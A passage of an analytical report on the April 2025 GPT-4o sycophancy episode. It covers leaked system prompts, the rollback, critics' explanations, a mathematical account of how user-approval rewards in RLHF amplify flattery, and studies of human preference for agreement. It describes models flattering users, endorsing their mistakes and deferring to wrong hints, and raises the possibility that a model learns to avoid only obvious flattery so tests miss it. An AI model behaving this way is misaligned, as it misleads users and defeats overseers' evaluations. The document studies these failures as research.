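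The leaked prompts support OpenAI's denial that the vibe line caused the sycophancy. *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025), posted by the same hacker, is a prompt dated 16 April for two other OpenAI models. It contains almost the same sentence about the user's vibe and also encourages follow-up questions. The wording was therefore in use at least nine days before the April update, in models that were not the target of the late-April complaints. Still, people had understandable reasons to blame the first version. An instruction to match the user's mood could plausibly make a model join in with anger or delusion, and an instruction to ask follow-up questions could make it seem eager to prolong a conversation, which was one of Model Behavior's complaints about HH.

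The old instructions might still have worsened a model already inclined to flatter, but they cannot have been the whole cause, or changing them on Sunday would have fixed the problem. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, quoted by VentureBeat, said only that GPT-4o "should be slightly better" after the change, and within a day the company was replacing the model itself. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said in a comment reported by The Decoder that once training has made a model sycophantic, nobody can switch that off from the prompt, which is probably why the change was not enough.

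Leaked prompts may be inaccurate because a model can make mistakes when reproducing its instructions. The April copy also came from a session with memory turned off, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT used stored facts about users. OpenAI said that memory may have made the sycophancy worse.

### The version that came back

Published accounts differ on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and the Times names GG, the version from late March. The Times is almost certainly right. OpenAI wrote in its 29 April release notes that it had reverted "the most recent update" to GPT-4o, and the update before that one is dated 27 March. Restoring the November version would also have undone the January and March changes. The confusion may have arisen because the March version had no dated name in the API. OpenAI had written in March that a dated model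 with the same improvements would follow in the coming weeks.

The question matters because GG was apparently sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI kept it because it had improved in mathematics, science and coding, and going back further would have lost those gains. As evidence that GG flattered people, they cite Altman's post about "the last couple of" updates, so the Times article and the post are not independent sources on this point.

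There are other signs that the problem was older. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Some of those emails may predate even GG, which came out on the 27th. When the April update appeared, the software engineer Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months and that the update had made it worse. Altman conceded almost immediately that the new version still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, as The Decoder reported on 26 April. Two weeks after the withdrawal, there was little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything, according to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*.

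People who have just read about a flattering chatbot will notice flattery they would once have ignored. This could explain some of the complaints made after the scandal, but not those made before it.

A thumbs signal introduced in HH could explain why ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic in late April, but not why it was already sycophantic before then. The earlier sycophancy may have come from the older practice of choosing versions that users preferred, which would have had several updates to take effect. It may also have come from the paid raters' own preference for agreeable answers, or from some earlier use of thumbs data that OpenAI has not described. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the total sycophancy predated the April increase. The rollback removed only that increase, and the restored model may have looked better than it was because people were comparing it with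 an unusually sycophantic one.

### What the critics blamed

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's second post but thought it risky to include thumbs-up data in the reward at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is true but doesn't justify using thumbs-up data. Training on thumbs-down alone might satisfy both sides, but if people also press thumbs-down when a model corrects them, punishing those answers would encourage agreement too.

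Lambert blames the way the new reward interacted with the others. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one, and that a reward for predicted thumbs-up ratings was probably too easy to exploit. A model can add a compliment to nearly any answer, but it has to master each subject separately to answer correctly. "Always" is too strong, because a model gains little from an easy reward with a tiny weight. Still, the argument explains how a reward could do more damage than its weight would suggest, and it fits OpenAI's belief that the changes had weakened its primary reward. Lambert adds that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests.

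Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" in posts quoted by VentureBeat, and said the same thing was happening at Microsoft. On this view, removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward would not be enough, because A/B tests would still favour models that please users. "Inevitable" goes further than the evidence, since a company can also test models for flattery before choosing one and reject the A/B winner if it fails, though OpenAI had no such test in April.

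Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported a broader charge by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, in effect answered this when she told the Times that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show that, but people also come back to a chatbot that tells them they are geniuses, and a count of visits cannot separate them from the people it has helped. The Times's account of HH partly supports Mowshowitz, because it shows that OpenAI used a measure of engagement to choose its model. It does not show that anyone wanted to hook users even if that meant helping them less.

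Mowshowitz also attacked the launch decision. He argued that if expert testers collectively sense that something is wrong, the company should not launch until it has found out what, and those who want to proceed should have to persuade the testers. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch only partly meets this demand. Giving testers a real veto would cause delays because, as Lambert points out, models often feel odd for reasons that are hard to name. After April, delay looks like a small drawback for a product so widely used.

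Mowshowitz also argued that a problem can return after it has been fixed. If OpenAI was right that the update weakened its primary reward signal, adding a new signal can undo an old fix even when nobody changes the fix itself, so a company has to keep testing for problems it thinks it has solved. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, but Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec. OpenAI said it was working to measure more of the document but warned, realistically, that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use would continue to reveal problems.

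Lambert also objected to offering everybody the same default model. Lambert suggests that the April update might have been a better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI largely agreed that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. That choice helps people who find praise irritating, but it does much less for someone who likes being told that a bad plan is brilliant, because that person has no reason to change the setting.

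Adler doubted that telling the model "to not be sycophantic" would fix the problem, and told Goldman that it might instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked what tests for sycophancy would have revealed if OpenAI had run them. A test that counts words like "genius" would catch the reply about the stick. It would miss the sycophancy if a model gave Goldman's outline two sober paragraphs of encouragement without mentioning that the central idea didn't work.

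## Why adding user approval to the reward can produce flattery

Mark Chen said that training for thumbs-up can produce sycophancy if OpenAI balances it incorrectly against other rewards, but he did not say what a correct balance would be. Shapira and colleagues analyzed that balance mathematically in work they presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Their main result holds for any reward and any unwanted behavior, so it also applies when a company adds a second reward to one that already works.

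### What training does to each answer

For a prompt x, a model gives every possible answer y some probability. Call this probability π₀(y|x) before reinforcement learning and π(y|x) afterwards, and let r(x,y) be the reward for answer y. In the usual formulation of RLHF, training looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x,y) under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first part is the average score of the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and it equals zero only if the probabilities haven't changed. Subtracting it discourages the model from discarding what it learned earlier to gain a few high-scoring answers. The number β controls the size of this penalty. A large β makes the penalty small, so it represents strong optimization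 pressure.

The problem has an exact solution, π₁:

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To prove the result, Shapira and colleagues show that the quantity above equals (1/β) · ln Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₁). Training cannot affect the first term, so the quantity is largest when the KL divergence is smallest, which happens when π equals π₁.

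Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If β is 5 and one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65. An answer that the original model would never give still has a probability of zero, however high its score.

### When flattery grows

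Let g(x,y) be 1 if an answer is flattering and 0 if it is candid. The average of g is then the share of flattering answers, and the covariance theorem gives the change in that share:

share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

The covariance, taken over the original model's answers, is positive when g and e^(βr) tend to be high together. Training therefore makes flattery more common exactly when the original model's flattering answers tend to get larger multipliers. A reward can have this effect without being based on flattery. For example, a reward for sounding confident would increase flattery if flattering answers sounded more confident.

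With only two groups of answers the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the original share of flattering answers, M_f the average multiplier e^(βr) among them, and M_c the average multiplier among candid answers:

change in share = p · (1 − p) · (M_f − M_c) / Z(x)

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never flatters. Shapira and colleagues point out that this limits the growth of flattery on prompts where the original model is sure of the facts whatever the user believes. By the same reasoning, flattery can grow more when someone asks about a poem or a marriage, because the model has no settled answer.

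The same result is easier to use as odds:

odds of flattery after = odds before · M_f / M_c

When optimization pressure is weak, e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so comparing the multipliers amounts to comparing average rewards. Flattery then becomes more common if flattering answers receive a higher average reward than corrective ones.

### A worked example with two rewards

The numbers in this example are invented. The original model flatters in 20% of its answers, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and β is 5. On the primary reward, a candid answer scores 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. On user feedback, the candid answer scores 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. The company puts weight w on user feedback and 1 − w on the primary reward.

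At w = 0.2, the reward for candour is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and the reward for flattery is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Flattery's reward is 0.18 lower, so training multiplies its odds by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. Its new odds are about 0.10, which means about 9% of answers are flattering.

| Weight w on user feedback | Total reward for candour | Total reward for flattery | Flattery after training |
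|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 35% |

Suppose the previous version had w = 0 and the new one has w = 0.2. The total reward is still clearly higher for candid answers, and training still reduces flattery to well below its original 20%. But users see almost three times as much flattery in the new version as in the previous one. An engineer who checked only whether the total reward was higher for candid answers would miss this increase.

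When w is above 0.36, the total reward favours flattery, and harder training (a higher β) produces more of it. At w = 0.5, flattery has an advantage of only 0.15, but the rate of flattery rises from 23% when β is 1 to 83% when β is 20. At w = 0.2, harder training reduces flattery towards zero.

All this assumes that both versions started from the same original model. OpenAI's description of its method fits that assumption, since post-training begins with a pre-trained base model. If engineers had instead continued training the earlier version, which flattered in 3% of its answers, giving the thumbs signal a weight of 0.2 would have reduced flattery further, to about 1%. Only a weight above 0.36 would have increased it. OpenAI has not said how much one update inherits from the last, so knowing the reward weights would not be enough to tell whether the thumbs signal increased flattery.

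### Dilution and biased ratings

OpenAI said that the new signal helped weaken the primary reward and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The example can separate these effects if a useless signal that gives every answer 0.5 replaces the user-feedback signal. Flattery then ends at 5% instead of 9% when w = 0.2, and at 8% instead of 35% when w = 0.5. Even if the useless signal replaced the primary reward completely, flattery would only return to its original 20%. Weakening the primary reward can bring back flattery that this reward was suppressing, but flattery can rise above its original level only if users rate flattering answers higher.

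Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-4o flattered people before reinforcement learning. If it flattered them a great deal, the April update's sycophancy might be explained just by user ratings diluting the other reward signals, and the content of the ratings would hardly matter.

Whether dilution happens depends on how the signals are combined. In the example, more weight on one signal means less on the other. If the company kept the primary reward at full strength and added the useless signal on top, candour would still lead by 0.4. Some training methods, however, rescale the total. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes one called GRPO, which scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same prompt, divided by the spread of those rewards. If the new signal varied as much as the primary one, but independently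 of it, it would widen the spread by a factor of √2 and reduce the primary reward's effect by about 30%. OpenAI hasn't said which method it uses.

The odds formula also helps explain how memory or fresher data could have contributed, as OpenAI's account suggests, even though neither scores answers. They could have changed the starting odds. Suppose fresher data had doubled the original odds of flattery, so that the untrained share was 33% instead of 20%. With the old reward, the finished model would flatter in 6% of answers instead of 3%. With the old data and the new signal at w = 0.2, it would flatter in 9%. An engineer who had tested each change separately and added up the increases would expect about 12% from the two together. The combined rate would actually be 17%, because each change multiplies the odds. This is at least compatible with OpenAI's statement that each change looked beneficial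 alone.

### From biased ratings to a biased reward

A user-feedback signal favours flattery only if the people who gave the ratings did. Shapira and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to trace this bias from the ratings to the reward. Only pairs with one agreeing and one corrective answer show which kind people prefer. For each such pair, they convert the share of people who choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, then average the results across pairs. An ideal reward model would score agreeing answers higher than corrective ones by exactly that average.

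Training can amplify a mild preference for flattery because it moves the model towards whichever answer wins, rather than reproducing the split in people's choices. Suppose that 60% of people choose the agreeing answer in every mixed pair. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If this were the only reward and β were 5, training would multiply the odds of flattery by 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and flattery would rise from 20% of answers to about 65%.

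Raters' dislike of ridiculous flattery might not prevent this. If nine-tenths of the agreeing answers still win 60% of their comparisons, but the last tenth are so absurd that they lose 99%, the average score of agreeing answers falls slightly below that of corrective ones, and very gentle training would reduce flattery. At β = 5, flattery still rises to 63%, because training nearly eliminates the absurd answers and makes the rest more common. Shapira and colleagues give general versions of both effects: raters can prefer agreement in most pairs while the average reward favours correction, and strong training can reverse the direction that average rewards predict.

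This resembles Steven Adler's worry that a model might learn to avoid only obvious flattery. It fits the April update less well, because that update produced some very obvious flattery.

Real reward models predict people's choices imperfectly, but they can still learn enough of the bias to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward favours agreement if the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting preferences on mixed pairs, and both the true and the predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which is below the 0.41 in the example.

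Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. Raters may find such answers kinder. They may also share the user's mistake and so think the agreeing answer is correct. A hired rater shares the mistake only some of the time, whereas the person who wrote the prompt usually believes what it implies. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They did not test this, and John Schulman's similar suspicion is also a conjecture.

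ChatGPT users also mostly rate one answer at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the analysis of pairs does not apply directly. If the reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, its effect on flattery depends on the difference between the thumbs-up rates of flattering and candid answers to the same prompt. The covariance theorem applies in either case, because it does not depend on where the reward came from.

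### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took general-knowledge test questions and added a hint of what the user believed, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged the language model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the language model told to support the user and 64 with it told to put accuracy first. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

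The answers that agreed with the user got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

These rewards favoured correction on most prompts. Whether training on them would increase sycophancy overall depends on both the size of the reward gaps and the number of prompts that favour each kind of response. A comparison of two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model suggests that such training can increase sycophancy. The version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

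The researchers also used best-of-N sampling, drawing several answers from the fine-tuned version and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Much of this was inevitable because the same reward model that favoured agreement was used to choose the answers. The less obvious findings are that the reward's bias carried over from one model's answers to another's, and that a simple average predicted the direction of the change even under stronger selection.

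The two sets of answers in these tests came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. The reward models may therefore have given higher scores for an encouraging style rather than for agreement. This matters less for ChatGPT than for the theory, because excessive encouragement was a large part of what users complained about in April 2025. A more awkward problem is that some prompts contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses that it is blue.

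### A penalty for agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They look for the smallest correction that stops training from making such agreement more common, meaning the one that leaves the model closest, in KL, to what training would otherwise have produced. For a single prompt it is

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) · ln(M_f / M_c)

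The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and corrective answers but not the relative probabilities within each group. In the worked example at w = 0.5, a λ of 0.15 exactly cancels flattery's advantage and lowers flattery from 35% back to 20%.

But the original model flattered in 20% of its answers, and the product's previous version did so in only 3%. At w = 0.2, flattery nearly tripled from the previous version, yet the formula gives a penalty of zero because training still reduced flattery relative to the original model. To hold flattery at 3%, the company would need a penalty of 0.22. The formula only prevents reinforcement learning from making the model more sycophantic than it was originally, so a new version of the product can still flatter more than the previous one.

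Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Either version requires a program that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the mistake. Such detectors make errors, and a model training against one may learn to exploit them, perhaps by endorsing a belief through careful framing instead of open agreement. Excessive praise for a business plan is also hard to detect, because no answer key shows how much praise the plan deserves. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

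### Choosing the best-liked version

Best-of-N selection has its own theorem. Let U(y) be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than answer y. To be chosen from N draws, y must beat N − 1 others, which happens with probability U(y) raised to the power N − 1. The change in flattery is

share among chosen answers − share before = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Selecting the top-ranked answer therefore increases flattery if flattering answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, even though the model is unchanged. In the extreme case where every flattering answer outscores every candid one, the selected answer is candid only if all N sampled answers are candid. If 20% of the model's answers are flattering, the chance of selecting a flattering one is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 67% for five samples and 89% for ten.

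OpenAI made a similar choice between whole models when, according to the Times, it A/B tested a handful of GPT-4o candidates and chose the one users preferred. If 20% of the versions engineers might build were noticeably more flattering, and users always liked those best, OpenAI would end up with a flattering one 67% of the time when choosing from five picked at random.

The comparison is loose. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, while engineers design their candidates deliberately, and the candidates share most of their training. A single answer is either flattering or not, but a version of ChatGPT writes both kinds. Users may also like a version because it is funnier or better at code, so flattery might explain only a small part of its popularity. In a small A/B test, chance also affects which version wins. These differences would all make selection for flattery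 weaker than the 67% in the example.

A chosen answer is finished, but engineers may modify a chosen version to make the next one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average level of any trait changes through selection, which is again a covariance, and through mutation. Mutation could cancel the flattery that selection added, for example if engineers retrain the chosen version with a stronger rule against it, but it could also make flattery worse. The paper shows that even fitness, the quality being selected, is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low. By analogy, repeatedly choosing the version that users like best need not produce versions they like more and more.

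### Flattery without any approval in the reward

Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation to follow a single model through training. Over one training step, the change in a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step changed each answer's probability. This holds for any reward, so it also applies to traits that the reward ignores. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, he also got foxes with floppy ears. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking".

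The researchers tested it on a form of sycophancy. A model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint suggesting one of the four options, and earned a reward only for the correct answer. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. After 100 updates, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on the other models. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over training was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change.

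The close match confirms that the researchers could estimate the covariance well, but the equation is an identity, so it would hold whatever the cause. More importantly, a reward for correctness alone taught a model to defer to people. Deferring was a useful shortcut for a small model that was bad at arithmetic, but a far more capable model might benefit less from it.

This makes the ratings explanation of the April update harder to confirm. OpenAI changed several things at once, and any of them could have linked flattery to something the reward already favoured. The increase in flattery is therefore not enough to identify the thumbs signal as the cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, but the April episode lacks this kind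 of measurement.

### What the theory leaves open for GPT-4o

The theorems prove that a thumbs signal could have produced the April update's flattery, but whether it did depends on numbers OpenAI has not published: the scores each signal gave to flattering and candid answers, the weights, the strength of training, and how often the model flattered people initially. In the worked example, the flattery rate after adding user feedback ranges from 5% to 35%, depending on which reasonable-looking values are used.

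Shapira and colleagues also assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches its exact optimum separately for every prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and engineers stop training long before that optimum. Nathan Lambert argues that a model exploits the easiest reward first. His argument concerns the course of training, which the formula does not describe because it depends only on the final scores.

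Without retraining a model, OpenAI could narrow down how the user-feedback signal might have caused the flattery. It could collect flattering and candid answers to the same prompts and score them separately with the user-feedback signal and the primary reward. If the user-feedback signal gave both kinds similar scores, it could have caused the problem only by diluting the primary reward. If it gave the flattering answers clearly higher scores, OpenAI could check the signal's weight in the combined reward to see whether the difference was large enough to matter.

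## Whether people reward flattery when they rate answers

The case that user ratings caused the April update's sycophancy is much stronger if people rate flattering answers above candid ones. If they rated both alike, the ratings could only have diluted the other rewards. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023, is the usual source for the claim that people reward flattery.

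### The original finding

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. (HH stands for "helpful and harmless" and is unrelated to the GPT-4o version that OpenAI staff called HH.) GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, funnier, or closer to the user's views. A regression model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

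Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but even the strongest predictor changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement with the user.

This result is narrower than the claim that people prefer flattery. It applies to answers that are equally truthful, whereas an answer that endorses a mistake is usually less truthful than one that corrects it. GPT-4 also labeled which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so picking a vegetarian recipe after asking for one counts as a preference for agreement.

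A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a correction with an explanation and a reply that endorsed the mistake. To make the endorsements as persuasive as possible, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. People usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

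The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the answer endorsing the misconception higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. A reward model can therefore score a false answer higher partly because it is more detailed. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who did would probably be harder to persuade.

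Optimizing answers for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly matched its feedback on a text to the user's stated opinion of it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so this reward cannot have been the only cause.

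### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit at Meta of 41,783 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judge answers as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote on answers that usually come from two different models. In Community Alignment, which is meant to capture differences in people's values, participants in five countries choose among four answers.

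A language model classified each claim the user made as valid, invalid, contested or something else, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The audit's main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 355, less agreeable in 249 and tied in 396, a gap of 10.6 percentage points.

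| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

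In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when the user had a fact right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where the gap of 23.4 points concerns mistaken moral or personal claims, such as that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews. These cases are also the closest to the complaints about the April update.

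A stricter measure counts only agreement that the grader considered inappropriate. Preferred answers contained such agreement more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to disagree with the user when the user was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

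The preference for agreeable answers also depended on what users seemed to want. When Chatbot Arena users made claims that nobody could check, they favored the more agreeable answer by 17.2 points if they seemed defensive or eager for validation, and by 5.3 points if they invited criticism. When they made a false claim but invited criticism, they tended to prefer the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points.

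### Why the datasets disagree

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions given to raters explain some of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters may simply choose the answer they like, while the task in Community Alignment may lead people to think about values. If so, a company could reduce the bias by changing what it asks raters, although a thumbs button comes with no instructions.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and raters, and the audit did not have the same people judge the same answers under different instructions. Language does not seem to be the reason, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. Three of the audit's authors also worked on Community Alignment, which had the best result, although the audit used the same grader on all three datasets.

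The grader is a weak point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, and any two graders' verdicts on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they tied, matched in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gaps, so the true gaps may be larger.

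The audit also did not control for answer quality, which the 2023 regression tried to do. If a stronger model is both warmer and more accurate, it may win votes in Chatbot Arena for its accuracy, and those votes will appear in the audit as a preference for warmth. The 23.4-point gap therefore does not measure how much voters liked agreement for its own sake.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

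An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Some participants read GPT-4o's approving reply, and others read a version rewritten in the same style to reach the opposite verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified,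 and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

Participants rated the approving replies higher in quality in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 points in the live chat. They were also more willing to use the approving source again, by 0.83, 0.96 and 0.61 points. In the live chat, they trusted its competence and its morals more, by just under half a point each.

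People rated the approving chatbot higher, but after the live chat, those who had talked to it were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point out of seven, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

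In one respect, these experiments resemble ChatGPT's thumbs ratings more closely than the preference datasets do, because each participant rated a single source instead of choosing between two answers. But they compare approval with condemnation, and people may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval.

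The live chat results are also hard to interpret because the critical chatbot condemned everyone assigned to it, whatever they had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to rate it lower. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, in which Reddit users had already judged the person to be at fault, and the preference for approval was larger there. But reading about a stranger's quarrel is less like ordinary use of ChatGPT.

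### More flattery does not always earn more

In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The share who chose the sycophantic one was 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This supports the idea that flattery attracts people, although nearly half chose a different AI.

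*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also compared several degrees of sycophancy, but in discussions of people's opinions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for a version told to be objective and 4.41 for the ordinary model. People also trusted the ordinary model most on average, ahead of a version designed to be strongly sycophantic. The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic on the researchers' benchmarks, so people may like a moderate amount of sycophancy and gain nothing from more. Flattery did not prolong the conversations, which averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one.

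Obvious flattery may reduce trust. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems. In two studies, participants who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are only correlations, and people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to see its compliments as obsequious. But they suggest how the April update, whose replies were both excited and obsequious, could have pleased some users and repelled others.

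People may also fail to notice sycophancy. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the first, yet they rated both as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. It also didn't test the effect of praise, because the chatbots differed only in whether they agreed with the students. If a larger study found the same, ratings of technical help would not reward sycophancy, but training on them could still contribute to it by weakening the influence of other signals that discourage it.

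### Whether a small bias is enough

The evidence does not show that people generally prefer flattery. They usually preferred a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, and most of the overall preference for agreement in the Meta audit disappeared when it counted only inappropriate agreement. The evidence for a preference is much stronger when people are talking about their own conduct and want support. Chatbot Arena, whose voters are real users, also showed its largest published gap in that setting. This fits John Schulman's suspicion about people who rate replies to their own prompts, but no study here isolated the effect of raters writing their own prompts.

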